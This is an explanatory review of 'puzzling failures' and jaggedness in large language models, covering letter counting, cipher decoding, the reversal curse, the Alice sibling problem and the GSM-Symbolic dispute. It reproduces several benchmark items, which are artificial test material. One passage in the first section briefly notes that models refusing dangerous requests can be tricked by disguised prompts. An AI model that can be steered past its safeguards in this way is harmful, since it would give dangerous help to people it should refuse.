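# Puzzling failures of large pretrained models, and testing them across many kinds of task

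## What is a puzzling failure?

Large pretrained models are neural networks that developers first train on a very large, general body of text or images and then adapt to particular tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which do some very hard things well and some very easy things badly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it by working with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean community certified the proof as correct a day later in its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*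 (2026).

In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) published a set of questions that people find easy but leading models still sometimes miss. One includes a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

### Three conditions

The phrase "puzzling failures" comes from Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, who applied it to pretrained models that otherwise perform extraordinarily well. An error counts as a puzzling failure if it meets three conditions:

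- most people find the task easy;
- the same model passes tasks that people find harder, or tasks that are nearly identical;
- the prompt, meaning the text and images that a user gives the model, contains everything needed for the answer.

Without these conditions, the term would cover errors that need no special explanation. A model might fail to prove an open conjecture because the problem is hard. A small early model might miscount mugs, get sums wrong and lose track of what a paragraph is about because it is weak in general. A model with no access to the news might give the wrong score for last night's match because it lacks the information.

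The requirement about the prompt rules out many candidate questions. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of closely related questions, all built from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly and most of their human testers had solved. They discarded 115 for faults such as an ambiguous picture or wording, a wrong reference answer, or a variant that had changed the task. A surprising answer from a model is therefore a reason to reread the question before calling the answer a failure.

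Melanie Mitchell, who studies artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, gives several examples in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can fail an elementary-school problem, and how it can answer a question in one wording but stumble over an equivalent one. Both clearly fit the definition. She also asks why a system that summarises real books accurately will summarise a nonexistent book just as confidently. No prompt can produce an accurate summary of a book that doesn't exist, so this error fits only if "I don't know that title" counts as the right answer, which most people would find easy to give. She also describes a model that refuses dangerous requests until someone disguises one with a clever prompt. Readers who see through the disguise at once will find this puzzling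 too, though security researchers mostly study it separately, as jailbreaking.

A word problem that Mitchell takes from researchers at Apple best illustrates what "nearly identical" means. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. How many kiwis does he have? The size of the five makes no difference, so the answer is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with an irrelevant remark like this than on the same problems without it.

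### The human pattern behind the puzzle

People's abilities come in clusters. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, and schools and employers rely on such links when they let one exam stand for many skills. Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that these links do not carry over to AI systems, and that tests designed for people can therefore mislead. A bar exam, for example, is designed for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet.

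Researchers call the resulting unevenness jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that people are also better at some tasks than others. They therefore compare a model with a large group of people, either typical adults or experts. A model counts as smooth if it shares the group's strengths and weaknesses, even if it is worse than the group by the same margin at every task. Their jaggedness index measures how far a model's profile departs from the human one.

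A puzzling failure is a single error, whereas jaggedness is a property of a model's whole profile of abilities, so a model can be jagged without having any puzzling failures. For example, it could beat the average adult at every task, by a wide margin at some and a narrow one at others, without ever failing at something easy.

Whether a failure is puzzling depends partly on the observer, who judges difficulty by human standards. Nobody is puzzled that a pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but cannot read a sentence, because nobody expects it to read. Tasks can also rank differently in difficulty for people and models. People who tried the questions of Kelly and colleagues did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did best on tasks such as counting objects, which were among the models' weakest.

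Expectations matter because people act on them. Morris and colleagues warn that users who have seen what a model does best may overestimate how well it does everything else, and so trust it too much. Human judgments of difficulty also matter less when a model fails one of two nearly identical tasks than when it fails an "easy" one. If a model answers a question correctly but answers a paraphrase differently, its two answers conflict regardless of what people find hard.

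Mitchell observes that most people picture a chatbot as an individual mind, partly because it writes fluently and uses "I", and that this makes giving it an IQ test seem natural. In The Yale Review, she describes some scholars who would rather class language models with libraries, markets and the printing press, as technologies through which people draw on what others have gathered. Nobody is puzzled when a library with a superb collection on number theory has nothing useful on crockery. The comparison is harder to maintain when a language model helps to produce a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

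### How the models work and how researchers test them

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word, not a letter. A common word may be one token, while a rare word may be split into several. The software replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network then transforms these vectors layer by layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

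Pretraining a language model consists mainly of next-token prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Mitchell's example in The Yale Review is a sentence about a professor who gave a student "a lower grade than he". A trained model gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" almost none. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the usual penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Back-propagation calculates how much each of the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) contributed to the penalty, and the training program adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. Truth and correct arithmetic lower the penalty only where they help to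 predict the text.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and more specific body of data. For chatbots, this data includes conversations and human workers' choices of the best of several responses. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Morris and colleagues say this might make models more jagged, because it drives them towards specific goals, but leave the question to future measurement.

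A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Usually, an image encoder splits the image into small patches and turns each into a vector. Another trained layer then converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside the text tokens.

Recent models can also write intermediate text before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 tokens of this text at low effort and 6,616 at high effort.

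To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. One popular benchmark, GSM8K, has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. A model's score on it means less if the items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. As an example, Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Contamination can make a failure less puzzling. If a model solved a problem by memorising it, that success wasn't evidence of the skill, so its failure on a close variant needs no special explanation.

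Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Tran and colleagues give the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs, which may then be given a drawing of a dog or an image of a coyote, which belongs to none of the classes in its training data. Such a shift can reveal that a model's correct answers depended on an irrelevant cue. Mitchell cites a network that classified skin lesions very accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images. The network would lose that cue in a clinic where no lesion is photographed with a ruler.

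The word "probing" has two unrelated uses in this field. Diverse probing means testing one model on many kinds of task and using only its answers to find where it fails. An internal probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the number of objects in a picture, from a network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers its layers compute. An internal probe can detect information inside a network even when the network's answer is wrong.

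### History of the idea

In 1988, before large language models existed, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers needed much less computation for high-level reasoning than for low-level perception. Machines could therefore excel at tasks people find demanding and struggle with ones that seem basic. This became known as Moravec's paradox, but it concerned separate programs. A program that played checkers had little in common with one that steered a robot, so nobody would have judged one by how well the other worked.

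In neural networks, the unevenness appeared within a single system. Morris and colleagues trace it to 2013 work by Szegedy and others, which described "intrinsic blind spots" in these networks. An image classifier could label a photograph correctly, then mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. In 2020, GPT-3 made the pattern easy for anyone to recognise. It did well on complex language tasks after seeing only a few examples, but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

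In 2022 Tran and colleagues opened their paper with the "puzzling failures" of pretrained models and concluded that probing these models in diverse ways is "therefore critical to the field". They observed that deep learning had succeeded mostly on narrowly bounded tasks, where the test inputs were close to the training data, and they tested their own models on ten types of task. Their conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody can work out a model's failures from its successes, since otherwise a few well-chosen tests would be enough.

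A year later, in September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors reported an experiment with management consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. On July 25, 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the term "jagged intelligence" for models that solve complex mathematical problems but fail at what he called very dumb ones. His example was a model that could not tell which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term.

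In June 2026 Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that the failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". She thinks they arguably stem from limits built into networks trained to mimic human language. People seek out information, intervene in the world, have bodies, and care about the consequences of what they do, whereas a language model passively predicts tokens. She quotes Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that no system trained on language alone will ever approximate human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued instead that to predict the next word well, a network has to learn a model of the world that the text describes. But in late 2025 he also said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Both sides accept that the failures are real but disagree about how much a network can learn about the world from predicting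 text.

The Riemann proof, which came five months after Mitchell's essay, is evidence against a low limit on what these systems can do, although they no longer learn from language alone. It does not explain why they fail on the mugs. The lack of a body, as Mitchell argues, might explain that failure, but it is less clear why it should make a model get a sum wrong when the problem includes an irrelevant remark. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but they allow that it may belong to one stage of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and so acquire whatever skills it lacked.

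## Why do fluent models slip on letters, digits and unlikely strings?

A single line of text is enough to trigger several of the best-known failures. A model miscounts the letters in a word, misjudges which of two decimals is larger, garbles a simple cipher, or names a film star's mother but cannot name her famous son when given her name. Researchers have linked most of these errors to three features of language models: the models read tokens rather than letters, are biased towards common text, and learn a fact in the order in which their training text states it. The classic demonstrations date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have overcome some of these failures more fully than others.

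### Tokens hide spelling

The word "strawberry" contains three r's, but for a long time even the largest models said it had two. The usual explanation starts with the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network receives it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that modern models use byte-pair encoding, which chooses tokens by frequency. The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, which for GPT-4 was about 100,000 tokens. The resulting tokens need not match syllables or units of meaning.

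GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*). The network therefore receives three vectors, which do not directly show the letters in each token. To count the r's in one step, it must have learned that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and then add them up. It must also learn the spelling for many different splits, because capitals, a leading space or an opening bracket can each change how the word is divided. The variants of "strawberry" listed in the paper use 22 different tokens in total.

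A model that can write before it answers can count letters more easily by spelling the word out, which turns each letter into its own token, and then counting those tokens. This works only if the model has learned how its tokens are spelled, as large models have. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, and the models got 99.8% and 99.9% right. But knowing a word's spelling is evidently not enough to count its letters reliably. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) asked OpenAI's later GPT-4o to count the r's in each of 7,790 English words, and the model often failed.

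Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside small open models with 2 to 9 billion weights to find where letter counting fails. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the right answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3, and took the most probable next token as the answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. But in most layers, probes could read the right count from the activations at the word's last token more than 80% of the time. The final layers shifted probability away from the right count and towards a default answer, which for Qwen2.5-3B was always "1".

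Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count and then suppress it. It is hard to establish with a probe that the models compute the count, because the probe may learn to combine scattered information about letters into a count that the network never computed. The probes also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction, so some of the information may not reach that point.

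Two experiments show that tokens do contribute to the errors. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) used strings designed to make models split the same counting problem in different ways. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, accuracy at counting the letter "a" was 8.4% with one split and 24.0% with another, although the model reasoned step by step both times. Rabe and colleagues trained two models of about 800 million weights on identical data, but in one they mixed each token's vector with vectors for its individual characters. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. A model given the characters must still learn to use them, however, as neither model spelled a single word backwards in 100 attempts.

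By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the plain strawberry question correctly. Rabe and colleagues present signs that developers had trained them on it. Within a few attempts, they also found variants that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got wrong, including made-up words and a "strawberry" with an extra r. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they show that the error persisted but not how common it was. A model that can run code can use a one-line program instead of counting letters itself.

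The cause of Karpathy's example, the confusion over 9.11 and 9.9, is less certain. It may be tokenisation. A tokeniser that keeps short runs of digits together splits the numbers into "9", "." and "11", and "9", "." and "9", which could lead a model to compare 11 with 9. Or the model may treat the numbers as software versions or document sections, which are common in training data and where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Telling the model that the numbers are lengths in metres would help separate these explanations, because it would rule out the second interpretation without changing the tokens. In either case, a model can avoid the error by first writing 9.9 as 9.90.

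### The pull of likely text

If the version-number explanation is right, the decimal error is one case of a much broader tendency. McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that models drift towards text that is common in their training data, even when only one answer is correct. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests from two models to five. "Autoregression" here means next-token prediction.

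Their main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". A model that decodes such a message is looking for the most probable answer given the input, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

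The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer. The second, the prior, measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, so the prior would make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are imperfect, so it gives wrong answers a little likelihood, and one of them can score highest if its prior is large enough.

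Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right decoding of a message is an odd sentence with a likelihood of 0.9 and a prior of one in a billion. A wrong decoding has a likelihood of only 0.01, but it is a common sentence with a prior of one in a million. The products are 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the right answer and 10⁻⁸ for the wrong one. The wrong answer wins by about 11 to 1 because its 1,000-to-1 advantage in the prior outweighs the right answer's 90-to-1 advantage in likelihood. More practice with the cipher would help. If it reduced the wrong answer's likelihood to 0.0001, the right answer would win by 9 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network trained to predict text should behave much as if it multiplied these numbers, not that it does so.

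If the argument is right, models should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, and also on rare tasks, because less practice leaves their likelihoods less accurate. To test the first prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones, and shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To test the second, they paired common tasks with rare ones of about the same difficulty. The table gives GPT-4's results from the 2023 paper.

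| Task | Likely or common case | Accuracy | Unlikely or rare case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to *x* | (9/5)*x* + 32 | 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0% |
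| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending | 82% | Descending | 80% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a shift of 3 gives the cipher Julius Caesar used. The last row is a check, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 did about equally well at both.

GPT-4's wrong answers also fit the argument that it favors likely text. When a rot-13 message said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded the verb as "changed". With a shift cipher of 10, which it almost never decoded correctly, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". In that case the model had got almost no information from the cipher, so its prior determined the output.

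Some numbers are also more common than others, and web text contains "30" far more often than "29". McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 words, with 30 lists of each length, and asked how many words each list contained. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the correct number is in web text and 0.70 with how large that number is. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29.

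People also find likely sentences easier to process, and a shuffled sentence is harder for anyone to hold in mind, so the sentence results alone might not be very strange. McCoy and colleagues did not give their tasks to people for comparison. The paired ciphers are better evidence of a strange failure, because someone who can shift letters by three places can also shift them by two. The researchers also mostly asked the models to answer immediately. When they let GPT-4 work through the cipher step by step, it did much better, but likely answers and common shifts were still easier.

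OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was a harder test of the argument because OpenAI had trained it specifically to reason in intermediate text before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 formed acronyms from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared, but it came back when they made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with the letter i. The gap between likely and unlikely answers was more persistent. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely, and it tended to write more intermediate text for the unlikely ones. But o1 is now two years old, so its cipher scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

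In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested whether 205 models could count the identical items in a string, such as a row of a's with commas between them. They lengthened the strings until a model no longer gave the exact count most of the time. Among models whose limit they could measure, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy stayed near 100% as the strings grew, then collapsed within a narrow range of lengths.

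How text is split into tokens and how likely the answer is as text both seem to affect counting. One leading model could count up to 89 items when commas separated them, but only 19 when section signs did. Across 16 models and 11 such formats, however, format accounted for only 6% of the variation in this limit, and the choice of model for 77%. Many wrong answers were round numbers whatever the true count, as we would expect from McCoy and colleagues' argument. That argument fits other errors less well. Of the 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. It made similar errors when it answered in words or separate digits, so the missing hundred was not a slip in writing out the final number.

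When Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. On a different task, tracking objects as they swap places, reasoning helped 12 of 13 models and raised the median limit more than fourfold. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help only when a model can tie each note to a place in the input. It can match "After the third swap, the ball is in the red box" to a particular event, but "forty so far" doesn't show which "a" it has reached in a row of identical ones.

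A person would avoid this problem by crossing items off. A model could try to number the items as it copies out the row, but the two models that Dai and Fan asked to copy such a row made mistakes after a few hundred items. Dai and Fan ran the counting tests with tools switched off, so the limits do not apply to a model that can pass the string to a program.

### Facts learned in one direction

Tokens and priors affect how a model handles the text in front of it, while the reversal curse affects what it can recall from training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. People make this step without noticing. Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was.

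Berglund and colleagues invented facts to be sure that a model had been trained on each one in only one order. One was that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, paraphrased each one 30 times without changing its order, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. For facts written with the description first, the model gave the right name when prompted with the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description when prompted with the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts written with the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0% of the time.

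The model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Larger models did no better. Adding other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed, did not help either.

Berglund and colleagues then tested real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This evidence is weaker than the results with invented facts, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data and had selected the pairs by asking for the parent, which guaranteed a good score in that direction. OpenAI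 might also have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, but Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

The reversal curse does not apply to facts stated in the prompt. If a user writes that A is B, the model can readily answer a question about B. The failure therefore comes from how models store facts during training, not from a general inability to reverse a sentence.

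Next-token prediction is a natural explanation. When the training text reads "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", the network is trained to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyzes this mathematically for very simple networks. In these networks, the weight from A to B is separate from the weight from B to A, so training can increase the first without changing the second.

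If left-to-right prediction causes the reversal curse, models trained on a different task should avoid it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model called GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Diffusion language models, which start with hidden tokens and fill them in using the text on both sides, also do well. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), one was immune to the curse at every amount of training data. But left-to-right prediction does not make the curse inevitable, since *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a way to remove it by changing only the training data. An earlier remedy, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), is to train on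 every text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact.

A model may pass a reversal test without treating the two directions as one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), researchers hid parts of the training sentences and made the network predict them, which eased the reversal curse. When they combined this with ordinary next-token prediction, reverse accuracy was zero unless training had sometimes hidden the item that the reverse question asked for. Even in the successful networks, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. The networks seemed to have learned two facts where a person would learn one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains how a diffusion model can reuse what it learned from the forward sentence, but leaves open whether the model has learned that "parent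 of" is the inverse of "child of".

The gap has become much smaller in large commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares 13 models on direct and reverse questions about real facts, and all but one recalled less in reverse. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and letting models reason before answering narrowed the difference. Part of the improvement may come from larger training sets, which are more likely to state a fact in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues point out that larger training sets can never do this for every fact, because most facts appear only rarely, even in trillions of tokens.

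The same 2026 comparison included multiple-choice questions, and on these the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. The researchers conclude that the models store the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. This does not quite follow, because a model that sees "Tom Cruise" among the options can use the forward fact alone to check whether his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model list likely sons and check each one. Real facts cannot easily separate these possibilities, because nobody outside the companies knows the order in which a model's training data stated them. Repeating the 2023 experiment on a current model, with newly invented facts, would be a cleaner test.

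## Why does a model solve a problem and then fail a small variation of it?

Berglund and colleagues invented the facts they used to test for the reversal curse, so they knew what the model had seen. For most skills, nobody outside the company that trained a model knows this. Researchers therefore often take a problem that a model solves, keep its logic, change something that should not matter, and compare the scores. They may change the names, the numbers or a single condition, for example by asking how many pears Priya has left instead of how many apples Sam has left. If the model's accuracy drops sharply, it may have learned a template, a solution tied to how such problems usually look, rather than a general procedure.

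A drop alone does not establish this. The new version may be ambiguous, or harder because its numbers are larger, or the difference may be chance. A real drop has three main explanations, which can overlap:

- contamination: the model met the original problem in training, so it should do well on published versions and badly on unpublished ones;
- template matching: the model applies the solution that usually goes with problems of that appearance, so its wrong answer should be the right answer to a more common problem;
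- elicitation failure: the model has the knowledge or skill it needs but does not use it under that prompt, so a reworded prompt that adds no facts should fix the error.

### The Alice problem

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does each brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If she has N brothers and M sisters, and they all have the same parents, each brother has M + 1 sisters, whatever N is.

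Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, wrote four versions of this problem that differed only in N and M, neither above seven. They tested each model on every version at least 30 times per prompt, and some prompts told the model to think carefully. The models dated largely from 2024, and most averaged below 40% correct. Command R+, a large model from Cohere, never gave a right answer. The best were GPT-4o at 59%, Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%.

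These averages combine very different results. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, whichever prompt the researchers used. This is stranger than failing all four versions, which a model would do if it always forgot to count Alice. A model with the right procedure would pass them all.

The researchers then kept the sentence about Alice's brothers and sisters and changed only the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had scored almost zero on the original did well on these control problems, and the swings mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and requires a model to infer from "she" that Alice is a girl. So the models could read the numbers, add them, and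 count Alice among the girls, but they could not reliably do the same sum when asked how many sisters a brother has.

Asking the question several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped, because the most common answer was wrong on the low-scoring versions. The models often gave confident explanations for their wrong answers.

The problem became public in May 2024, so the researchers could check later models for contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, was nearly always right on the original problem and on a version with Bob in place of Alice. It did much worse on a similar problem about both Alice and Bob, which was still unpublished when the model came out. The researchers then fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most versions of that problem,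 but it still failed the problem about both Alice and Bob.

The fine-tuning experiment shows that contamination can produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude. Only someone who trains a model from scratch, usually a small one, can be sure what was in its training data. Contamination also doesn't explain why the earlier models failed. Template matching might, because "six" in the example above is the answer to the more common question of how many sisters Alice has. But it isn't obvious why a template would work for some small numbers and not others.

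Models trained to reason before answering did better. To reduce the risk of contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues gave them newer problems, including one that replaced brothers and sisters with male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder mathematics problems, but only 58.8% on the friends problem. A smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the newer problems, and their scores varied only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, and the newest models they tested date from mid-2025. The results are therefore much better evidence that high benchmark scores can hide such failures than that current models have them.

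### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over it

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the method used on the Alice problem to 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of elementary-school word problems. They turned each question into a template by marking its names and numbers as variables. They then gave each variable a range of values and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They generated 50 new questions from each template, 5,000 in all, and compared 25 models' scores on these and on the original 100.

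They also made sets of harder questions. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call when the rate falls after 10 minutes. A harder version adds a second fall after 25 minutes and a discount on bills above $10. In another set, called GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), each question contains a remark that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. The table gives some scores.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
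|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

Changing only the names in a problem lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The results with added conditions are weak evidence for this, because those questions are harder for people too. The results with irrelevant remarks are more striking. In the kiwi problem from the first section, Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. That would be the right answer to a more ordinary problem in which Oliver had eaten five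 or given them away, so it is the kind of error the hypothesis predicts. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark made little difference to some of them, although it helped some weaker models considerably.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to the statistics. If a model gets each of 100 questions right with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its score is √(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)), which is 4 when *p* is 0.8. Scores from 72 to 88 would then be unremarkable. On the questions with new names and numbers, they found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse and one, the basic version of Llama 3 8B, did better. They found weak evidence of a general decline when they analyzed groups of models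 together.

Ivanova and colleagues also suggested that larger numbers could explain any real decline, because models make more mistakes in larger sums. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template used totals between 100 and 500. They calculated that larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this question by 4.5 points, compared with the 5.9 points it lost across the whole set.

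In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results were not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will still get it right when only the names change, so the score should hardly vary. Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved. They also checked its arithmetic. On the questions with new numbers, 98.3% of its equations were correct, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. Even over five steps, that 0.6-point gap would lower the score by only about 3 points, but the score had fallen by 7.9. This is a fair reply for one model, but sometimes failing a renamed question makes a model unreliable, which is a much weaker criticism than saying it cannot reason.

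Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Because 50 versions of one question are not independent of each other, their analysis allowed each template to have its own difficulty. Performance changed significantly in only eight models. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

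They then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what made the drop disappear. The causes seemed to differ from model to model:

- Gemma 2B recovered when the examples listed the given quantities before solving the problem, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to.
- Phi-2 recovered when it could write a program to do the sums, so its weakness was probably arithmetic.
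- Llama 3 8B often gave no answer at all when the format changed, as if following the format and solving the problem were too much at once.
- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, dropped only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it.

Długosz and colleagues attribute only the last two cases to patterns learned from training data. Their conclusion about Gemma 2 9B agrees with Mirzadeh and colleagues' arithmetic check. But the model's performance drop vanished under all the other prompts, so it may just have been sensitive to format. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent.

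The effect of irrelevant remarks held up better in statistical tests, with Ivanova and colleagues finding that every model did significantly worse when they were added. But it is unclear whether the remarks were really irrelevant. One original question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer, $60, ignores the donations. Both o1-preview and o1-mini took them into account and answered $39. A person might well do the same, since it is hard to see why else the question would mention them.

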